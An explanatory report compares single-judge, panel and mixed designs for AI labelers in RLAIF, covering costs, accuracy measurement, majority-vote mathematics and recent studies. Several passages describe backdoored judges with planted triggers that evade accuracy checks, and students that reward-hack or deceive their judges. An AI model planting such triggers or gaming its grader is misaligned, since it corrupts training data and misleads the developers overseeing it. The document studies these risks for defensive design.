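# Choosing an AI Labeler Panel: One Strong Judge, Several Weaker Independent Judges, or a Mix

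## What AI labelers do and why their independence matters

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model on the judgments of another. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. RLAIF replaces these workers with a model. The model being trained is called the student, and the model that scores or compares the student's answers is called the judge, or AI labeler. Several judges that label the same item form a panel, and a majority vote usually determines the panel's label.

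AI labeling has spread in large part because it is cheaper than human labeling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says a human comparison costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while a verdict from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

### From a verdict to a trained model

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), whose pipeline is still the easiest to follow. The student gets a prompt and writes two answers. The judge receives the prompt, both answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from sixteen. Under one of these principles, the judge picks the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The judge's input ends with "The answer is:", and the developers record the probability the judge gives to (A) and to (B) as the continuation. They rescale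 the two probabilities to sum to one and use them as the label.

Anthropic produced 182,831 such labels for harmlessness and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. It then trained a preference model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, on the combined set. During reinforcement learning, the student wrote new answers, the preference model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the student's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

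Take one invented item. A user's father takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the user asks whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A is a plain yes, with a recommendation of a particular brand. Answer B is a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so he should ask a pharmacist first. Suppose the judge puts 0.9 on B and 0.1 on A. A preference model of the usual kind turns the two answers' scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$, into a probability:

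$$P(B \text{ better than } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to bring this probability close to the label. For a label of 0.9, the gap $s_B - s_A$ that fits exactly is ln 9, or about 2.2. If B's label were 0.1 instead, training would pull the gap toward −2.2. No single item determines the scores, because the preference model has to fit several hundred thousand items with one set of weights. But a pattern that runs through many labels does affect the scores, and through them the student learns either to send people to the pharmacist or to recommend the brand.

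Some pipelines have fewer steps. The judge can supply rewards directly during reinforcement learning, without a preference model; the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists this option beside the older one. A developer can also skip reinforcement learning and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's while keeping the student close to a frozen copy of itself. If the judge's verdict is wrong, the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped, and that pair trains the student to favor the worse answer.

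Verdicts also differ in form. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise judging (one answer, one score), pairwise judging (two answers, as above) and listwise judging (a ranking of more than two). The judge may also get a rubric, a checklist for one prompt, instead of a general principle. Lambert reprints a rubric for a user who wants five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and its first criterion is that the answer contains exactly five.

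### A judge that someone has altered

Every judge gets items wrong. Al Masoud and colleagues note that verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, and Lambert notes that judges can favor their own writing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI preference labels are "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that judges consistently make the same kinds of errors. Even honest judges err systematically, so systematic error alone doesn't show that a judge has been tampered with.

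A compromised judge is one that someone has altered to give the labels they want on some items. Unlike with other faulty judges, a person chose which items it gets wrong and in which direction. The alteration typically works through a trigger, a feature of an item (such as a word or a topic) that makes the judge give the attacker's label. The judge labels other items normally. In the ibuprofen item, the trigger could be the brand's name. The attacker may not need much access. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tripled an adversary's score by putting a one-token trigger in 1% of a judge's training data.

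A single judge is a single point of failure. Every label comes from the same weights, and no item has a second verdict to check the first against. A label chosen by an attacker looks like any other in the finished dataset.

A trigger can easily escape the obvious safeguard, which is to compare the judge with people on a test set. Suppose an honest judge agrees with people on 80% of items, and a compromised version behaves identically except on one item in a thousand, where it is always wrong. The compromised judge's accuracy is 0.999 × 80%, or 79.92%, a drop of 0.08 percentage points. On a test set of 2,000 items, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, eleven times the drop. The drop would reach two standard errors only with roughly a million test items, and only if the trigger appears in the test set. It won't appear there if the attacker picked a rare string and plants it in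 the training prompts later. In a training set the size of Anthropic's harmlessness data, one item in a thousand comes to 183 labels, all biased in the same direction. Experiments would have to show whether 183 labels can change a student model's behavior, but checking the judge's average accuracy won't reveal them.

Average accuracy can mislead even without an attacker. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges whose scores are within 0.6 points of each other on three standard benchmarks. When each judge supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter student, the student kept improving under one but got worse under the other.

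Comparing the labels of two judges is a different check, and it needs no human labels. If the judges disagree on a tenth of all items but on most items that name a certain brand, something is wrong with one of them, though someone has to think of sorting the disagreements by brand to see this. Independence matters in practice because the check works only if the second judge doesn't have the same trigger, and it works better the less the two judges err on the same items.

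### What developers use now

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe a single judge. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account. The Japanese student model writes four answers to each prompt. The judge is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. For most prompts, it scores each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The best and worst answers become a DPO pair if the best scores above 6 and beats the worst by at least 2 points. Including pairs from a similar procedure for safety prompts, the smaller of the two student models had 154,561 pairs to train on.

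The same gpt-oss-120b had written most of the reasoning and answers that the student imitated at an earlier stage. It had also filtered them, keeping only samples it rated 5 out of 5 on all five criteria. A fault in that model could therefore have reached the student in three ways.

*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) uses programs to check answers to tasks involving mathematics, code and precise instructions. For open-ended chat, it uses one judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. It also builds some preference data without a judge, by treating an answer from Qwen3 32B as chosen and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better.

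NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare pairs of answers for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and the judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is built on the same Qwen3 model. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA instead used a judge from its own Nemotron line. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the shopping platform Shopee, uses a judge with only 8 billion parameters. When a reference answer exists, the model being trained receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

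*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs furthest from a panel. For tasks that no program can check, the student model both writes the answers and grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it at both jobs together. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. That may well be right for ordinary errors, but the design offers no protection against tampering, because anyone who alters the student also alters the judge.

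Panels are used, but mostly one step earlier, to label the data that trains a scoring model or judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of trained scoring models, the developers labeled preference data with an ensemble of language models that included OpenAI's o3. They also sampled models repeatedly and aggregated the results, which evens out chance variation but adds no independence, because a trigger affects every sample from the same model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each answer against a rubric, and the median score on each criterion becomes training data for one smaller judge. Taking the median is meant to reduce the noise of any single model, and it would also limit the influence of one corrupted scorer. But the smaller judge then assigns the rewards alone, so an attacker only has to alter that judge's file.

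### Three designs and four quantities

One option is to rely on a single frontier judge, built on one of the most capable models available at the time, for the quality of its labels. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to teach students creative writing. Larger judges brought substantial benefits, including when they were larger than the student. Judges that reasoned before answering scored higher on a fixed test than judges that only gave a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced better students in seven of eight matched settings. A 32-billion-parameter model evaluated the students, and a small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The results are stronger evidence for choosing a larger judge than for choosing one with higher test accuracy, and the judges tested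 were much smaller than frontier models.

The alternative is a panel of weaker open-weight judges from different developers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed panels of diverse models for evaluating model outputs. For training labels, the main attraction is that an attacker who corrupts one of three judges controls only one vote. On a triggered item, however, the attacker still wins if either honest judge errs in the same direction, and weaker judges err more often.

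A mixed design adds weaker, independent judges to the frontier judge, either to vote alongside it or only to raise an alarm. Items on which the judges disagree can be escalated to a further judge or a person. This design is meant to keep most of the strong judge's accuracy while making it possible to notice if someone has tampered with it. But a weak judge will often disagree with a strong one because the weak one is wrong, so most alarms will be false.

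The choice between these designs depends on four quantities. The first is accuracy, which is how often the final label is right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) cautions that a single figure for a judge's agreement with people can hide that judge's particular biases. It compared four judges, three of which had a bias on answer length that the fourth lacked.

The attacker's footprint is the smallest set of developers, files or services that an attacker must control to decide the label. The set has one member for a single judge and two for a majority vote of three, unless the panel's judges share a lineage, meaning they inherit weights, training data or a teacher model from a common source. Judges from different organizations can easily share a lineage. In the reports above, the Allen Institute's chat judge, the judge from Nemotron 3 Nano and Shopee's judge come from three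 organizations on two continents, but all three are Qwen3 models or descend from one.

Terms of use can also limit how many strong judges are available to a developer. Liu and colleagues ruled out OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama for building training data because the terms conflicted, or might have conflicted, with their plan to release everything openly. OpenAI's terms, for instance, restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

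At a cent per verdict, labeling a set the size of Anthropic's 182,831 comparisons would cost about $1,800 with one judge and $9,100 with five, compared with at least $180,000 for human labels. In reinforcement learning, the number of verdicts keeps growing because the judge has to grade for as long as the student trains. With sixteen answers to a prompt, comparing every pair, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, takes 120 verdicts. Comparing each answer with one fixed answer from another model, as in Nemotron 3.5, takes sixteen. A panel of five judges multiplies either number by five, for every prompt at every training step.

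## Measuring how much accuracy a weaker judge loses

A judge's accuracy depends on the kind of item. A model that reliably picks the better of two recipes may do no better than chance on two proofs. To find out how much accuracy a weaker judge would lose, a developer therefore has to test both judges on the actual task. This means taking prompts from the training set, having the student answer them, and comparing each judge's choices with those of trusted people.

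### Building the test

If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Measuring a judge's accuracy with a margin of error of 2 points takes about 865 trusted labels if the judge is right about 90% of the time, and about 1,540 if it is right about 80% of the time. Showing that one judge is more accurate than another takes fewer labels, provided both judge the same items. Suppose only the strong judge is right on 15% of items and only the weak judge is right on 5%, a 10-point gap in accuracy. With 200 items, the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

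Measuring accuracy separately for each type of item takes many more labels. If a developer splits 1,540 items into ten equal types, each type has only 154 items, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy grows to 6 points. It makes sense to pick a few important types in advance, such as medical questions, and collect extra labels for those.

The trusted labels will contain mistakes too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students reviewed recordings of AI agents operating a phone and marked whether each agent had completed its task. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Suppose a tenth of the trusted labels are wrong, for reasons unrelated to the judges' own errors. A judge that is right 90% of the time will then have a measured accuracy of 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1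 × 0.1), and one that is right 80% of the time will have a measured accuracy of 74%. The measured gap between them is eight points instead of ten.

In pairwise judging, the judge should see every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A judge that always picks the first answer then scores exactly 50%. If it saw each pair only once, its score would depend on how often the better answer came first.

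It also helps to separate a judge's ignorance from its biases. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) take human-labeled pairs and change something unrelated to quality. For example, they might support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 by citing an invented reference book. They count only pairs the judge got right before the change, so a different verdict afterward suggests that the fake citation swayed the judge, not that it is weak at arithmetic. Their benchmark covers twelve such biases, with 500 starting pairs for each.

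A judge that gives scores also has to tell answers apart. In reinforcement learning, the student usually writes several answers to a prompt, and training compares their rewards. If all the answers receive the same reward, the student learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore tracks how often two of a student's eight answers receive the same reward.

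### Ten judges on four datasets

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison of single judges. It tests four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, with Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro as reference judges.

LLMBar consists of pairs designed to mislead a judge. PandaLM covers a broad range of instructions, and the Arena sample contains people's preferences between chatbot answers. In Judge's Verdict, the judge assigns one of three grades to a single answer to a technical question, so guessing would score well below 50%.

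| Dataset | Items | Best judge | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | GLM-5.1, 90.0% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Arena | 1,997 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | GLM-5.1, 68.0% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

No judge is the most accurate on every dataset, and the loss from using a weaker one varies widely. Qwen3 32B trails the best judge by 22 points on LLMBar but by only 5 on Arena. Noise in Arena's labels may account for part of the difference, since noisy labels shrink the measured gaps between judges. Judge's Verdict is also of little use for testing whether a still stronger judge would be an improvement, because the best judge already matched its labels more closely than people did (0.620 against 0.562 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement).

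Larger models were not always more accurate judges. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved it on Arena. No further increase in size produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 judge did no better than the smallest. Each MiniMax release scored within 2.2 points of the one before it on the pairwise datasets.

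Stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the MiniMax models, with the newest release having the highest rate of the MiniMax group. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of bias toward length was 54.7% for Qwen3 1.7B and roughly 13% for MiniMax. Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with the flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped. On that dataset, a developer could therefore roughly rank the judges by accuracy without human labels.

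The study compared ten Chinese models and included no judge from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Its accuracy gaps are relative to the best of those ten, and they might be wider against a frontier judge.

### Frontier judges on hard items

Wang and colleagues directly compared five models from 2025, giving each the same simple prompt and 931 phone recordings. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.6V scored 85.7% and 84.9%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini scored 90.9% and 90.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 86.0%. The prompting method could matter more than the model, since GPT-5-mini's accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.8% across six methods. Testing a judge with one prompt therefore doesn't reliably show how accurate it will be when deployed with another.

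More recent models still struggle with research proposals. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiments from published machine learning papers with copies that each contain one methodological flaw. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the sound version both times. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. People who checked a sample estimated that 86% of the items were valid, so invalid items probably explain some of the 22-point shortfall. But the judges' errors were also systematic. Models were highly sensitive to order, and they favored flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

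*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a harder judgment, which is to predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

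Nineteen models from eight developers scored between 41% and 60%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, rising from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the benchmark can show that models trail researchers but can't rank most of the models. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues counted both among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

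Some of the models' mistakes on TASTE came from 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same motivating question. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, although the rubric warned against this. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 got 69% right on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from comparable runs, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18.

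The human standard is also open to criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. In the first round, researchers had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. Before the discussions, their labels matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. For work like this, replacing a frontier judge with a weaker one may lose very little accuracy, but only because the frontier judge's accuracy is already low, so neither should label such items unsupervised.

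### What random errors cost the student

Write the correct label as $y = +1$ if the first answer is better and $y = -1$ if the second is. Suppose the judge flips the label with probability $e$, whatever the item. The average label that training receives is then

$$(1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y$$

If a judge mislabels a fraction $e$ of items, the training signal is multiplied by $1-2e$, which is 0.8 for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 0.6 for one that is right 80% of the time. The scatter of individual labels stays about the same, as long as each item carries only a little information about what the student should learn. Averaging over $n$ items divides that scatter by $\sqrt{n}$, so the weaker judge has to label (0.8/0.6)² ≈ 1.78 times as many items to give an equally clear signal.

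For a dataset the size of Anthropic's, which has 182,831 comparisons, that means about 325,000. The factor rises steeply as accuracy falls. A judge at 65% accuracy needs 7.1 times as many items as one at 90%, and no number of items is enough for a judge at 50%.

Most experiments on random errors use tasks with checkable answers, where a program rewards correct solutions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) review several of them in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. One found that randomly flipping up to 40% of labels caused little loss in student performance. That is a smaller loss than the formula suggests, unless those students had more data than they needed. Another found a larger loss but could recover it with what amounts to a change in learning rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that random errors lower the student's final performance when the training budget is fixed and a penalty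 keeps the student close to its starting point, by an amount that depends strongly on the model.

### Errors that more data reinforces

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely on every kind of item, which is usually untrue in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world noise as "systematic and ambiguous".

Suppose one judge is right on 90% of items, and all its errors fall on the 10% where a short good answer competes with a long bad one. A second judge is right on 80% of items of every kind, with random errors. On the short-against-long items, the first judge has $e = 1$, so its signal is −1, which is full strength in the wrong direction. The second judge's signal there is +0.6, so its labels are better for training on these items even though its overall error rate is twice as high. Labeling more items averages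 out the second judge's errors, but it strengthens the preference for longer answers in a student trained on the first judge's labels. In the ibuprofen example, that student would learn to prefer a long, confident yes to a short warning.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic grading errors by training two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. The researchers deliberately added errors to a program that could otherwise grade every answer correctly. Random errors delayed learning but had no significant effect on the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

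Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the program accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and the students stopped improving before they matched clean training. When it accepted anything containing "Certainly", the students began their solutions with that word and also stalled early. When it accepted anything containing "python", performance fell almost to zero as the students learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output. In one example, the answer was −33.0534 when the correct sum was 79.637.

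The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A student could collapse even when the program initially accepted very few wrong answers, because the student learned to produce exactly those answers. Average accuracy on a fixed test set would not have revealed this. The keywords worked much like a compromised judge's trigger, which a student can also discover and start producing.

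Students trained on a fixed set of labeled pairs, as in DPO, can't search for a judge's weaknesses in this way, but they still learn any pattern in the labels. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that an error's harm depends mainly on whether the student can find and reproduce it. The paper rates the evidence as strong in a narrow range of settings and thin elsewhere. Open-ended chat, where developers most need AI judges, is mostly outside that range.

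### Students trained under weaker and stronger judges

Several experiments hold the student fixed and change the judge. Raychev and colleagues tested judges of up to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones produced students that were better at creative writing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of the larger gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train three students of 4 to 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b graded the students' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

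When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, every student eventually exploited its judge. Scores from the training judge climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it, so the developer still needed a better grader to know when to stop training.

Students trained by judges that reasoned before scoring got steadily rising grades from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these students, they found that it had learned to deceive the grader instead of answering well. The same student scored 89.6% on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5. These high grades are therefore no reason to reject Raychev and colleagues' finding that verdict-only judges usually produced better students.

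A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a test set also did not predict how gpt-oss-120b would grade the models trained with that judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.99 out of 100 for agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that had been trained on it scored 85.94. Models trained with the first judge got high rewards from it but poor grades from gpt-oss-120b, while models trained with the second got high grades from both.

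Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics, where correct answers are known. Judges accepted more and more of the students' answers during training, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the twelve combinations of student and judge. Rewarding the larger student for answers that were actually correct raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. Within a model family, students fooled the larger judge less thoroughly. Size was a poor guide across families, though. For judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, the measure of how thoroughly students fooled them leveled off at values between 0.37 and 0.85.

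Two other studies suggest that the benefit of a stronger judge levels off. *RANGER* (2026) used Mistral models as judges to reward an agent for finding relevant paths through a graph of information. Replacing a 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion one hurt the agent's performance badly and left it below an existing baseline. Moving up to 128 billion brought only a marginal gain. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that wrongly accepted answers do the most damage.

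In *QUBRIC* (2026), the judge scored answers against detailed rubrics. Three judges, including the open-weight Qwen3-235B and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, produced students of comparable quality. Sonnet 4.6 graded those students, so any bias in the grading should have favored the Sonnet judge's student. The Sonnet judge rewarded length, so more of its student's answers ran into the token limit. This is the most encouraging of these results for a developer considering open-weight judges, but it comes from a large model working from a rubric and is little evidence of how well small ones would do.

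Accuracy on the right test can still help predict which judge will train the better agent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with phone agents, the ranking of judges by accuracy on the 931 recordings matched the ranking of the agents trained with them. They also found that some judges were too strict and others too lenient, which overall accuracy doesn't show. None of these experiments compares 90% and 80% accurate labels while giving the weaker judge 1.78 times as many items, so the formula remains a planning estimate for random errors. A better guide is a small pilot that trains the same student briefly under each judge and has people grade the answers, since a student that has learned to fool one model may also fool another.

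## How much accuracy a vote recovers

A developer who doesn't want to depend on one strong judge can ask several weaker ones about each item and take the majority label. Take an invented case in which a frontier judge is right on 90% of items and each of three open-weight judges is right on 80%. If the weaker judges' errors are unrelated, the vote is right when all three are right, with probability $p^3$, or when exactly two are, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The sum is

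$$3p^2-2p^3$$

When three independent judges are each right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Voting nearly halves the error rate, from 20% to 10.4%, and puts the panel within half a point of the frontier judge. Five such judges would be more accurate than the frontier judge, at 94.2%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as more independent voters are added, provided each is right more than half the time.

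Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. If three independent judges are each right on only 40% of some type of item, their majority vote is right on 35.2%.

### Judges that err together

Language models tend to err on the same items. Error correlation measures how far they do, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If two judges are each wrong on a share $e$ of items and their error correlation is $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

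$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of items if their errors are uncorrelated, and on 10.4% if the correlation is 0.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine well-known models, so 0.4 is realistic.

Calculating the vote's accuracy takes an assumption beyond the correlation between pairs of judges, because that correlation doesn't determine how often all three are right together. Two simple assumptions give different answers.

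In the beta-binomial model, some items are harder than others, so each item has its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right. The judges vote independently given $q$. Across items, $q$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$, where $s = 1/\rho - 1$. In the example, $s$ is 1.5 and the parameters are 1.2 and 0.3. The average of $q^2$ is then 0.704 and the average of $q^3$ is 0.6437, so the vote is right on 82.5% of items (3 × 0.704 − 2 × 0.6437).

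In the shared-verdict model, all three judges give one common verdict on 40% of items and vote independently on the other 60%. The vote is then right on 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 89.6%, or 85.8%, of items.

| Three judges, each right on 80% | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 89.6% |
| Shared-verdict, correlation 0.4 | 62.7% | 23.0% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 85.8% |
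| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.4 | 64.4% | 18.1% | 10.7% | 6.8% | 82.5% |

In both correlated models, any given pair of judges is wrong together on 10.4% of items. The models differ in how often the third judge is also wrong on those items. Two wrong votes already make the majority wrong, so a third doesn't change the result. The shared-verdict model has more items where all three judges are wrong and fewer where exactly two are, so its majority vote is wrong less often.

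Panels with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation can have very different majority-vote accuracies, a general point that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes to Kaniovski (2010). For three judges who are each 80% accurate, with a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 70.4% to 89.6%. At worst, the vote is less accurate than one weak judge alone, and even at best it falls just short of the frontier judge's 90%.

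Adding judges raises accuracy less than it would if their errors were unrelated. In the beta-binomial model, five judges reach 83.3%, and larger panels never exceed about 85% because $q$ is below one half on roughly 15% of items. On those items, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The shared-verdict model predicts higher accuracy, but a panel still needs nine judges to pass 90%.

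A common summary of all this is the number of effective votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For $k$ judges, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as 1.67 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the count above 1/0.4, or 2.5. The formula measures independence, not quality, so three coin flips would count as three effective votes. The count also doesn't determine the vote's accuracy. Both correlated panels in the table have 1.67 effective votes, but their accuracies differ by more than three points.

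### Asking one model several times

Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on juries formed by sampling one judge several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and taking the majority vote. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the jury's accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM. The beta-binomial predictions missed by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than 2 points.

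Repeated samples from the same judge were strongly correlated on LLMBar, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of items when asked once, 47.5% when asked three times and 48.2% when asked five times. Repeated sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a panel, even on clean items.

Juries of different AI models also fell short of the accuracy that independent votes would give. But the evidence that the beta-binomial model fits closely comes only from repeated votes by one AI model, and errors could be correlated differently across different models.

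### Three small models against GPT-4

The modern case for panels starts with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at Cohere, combined three small models of the time: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared this panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel cost much less to run.

In the question-answering tests, a judge received a question, a short reference answer and a model's longer answer, and decided whether the longer answer was correct. Verga and colleagues scored the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when a judge agrees with people only as often as expected by chance and 1 when it always agrees.

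| Dataset | GPT-4 | Command R | Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, though it scored slightly below Haiku on HotpotQA. It also more closely matched the ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. The panel's correlation with that ranking was 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for the best single panel member.

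Voting explains little of the panel's lead over GPT-4 in question answering. A single small model beat GPT-4 in eight of the nine comparisons the table allows, and the panel beat its best member by at most 0.014. In two further tests, on questions that take several searches to answer, the panel trailed its best member by 0.002 and 0.015.

GPT-4's weak result also depended on its prompt. On Natural Questions, its kappa was 0.518 without examples, 0.627 with the standard prompt and 0.725 with a prompt that told it not to overthink the task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge when it only had to match an answer to a reference. When they gave the panel the prompt that suited GPT-4, the panel's kappa dropped to 0.699, below GPT-4's, mainly because GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509. Haiku scored about 0.75 with either prompt, so a developer could have used it alone, without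 GPT-4 or the panel, with almost no loss in kappa.

The study is weak evidence for a panel of open-weight judges. Command R was the only open-weight member, and the other two were proprietary models from frontier developers. The main task was also far easier than deciding which of two pieces of medical advice is better. Verga and colleagues call it "essentially a fuzzy string matching exercise", and they left mathematics and reasoning for later work.

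### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli argued against panels two years later. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets come from ChaosNLI, in which a hundred people labeled every item. On MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations. On RewardBench, the fourth dataset, it picks the better of two answers to a prompt, which is the closest of these tasks to AI labeling.

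| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a vote among independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The nine actual judges were all right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. When all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

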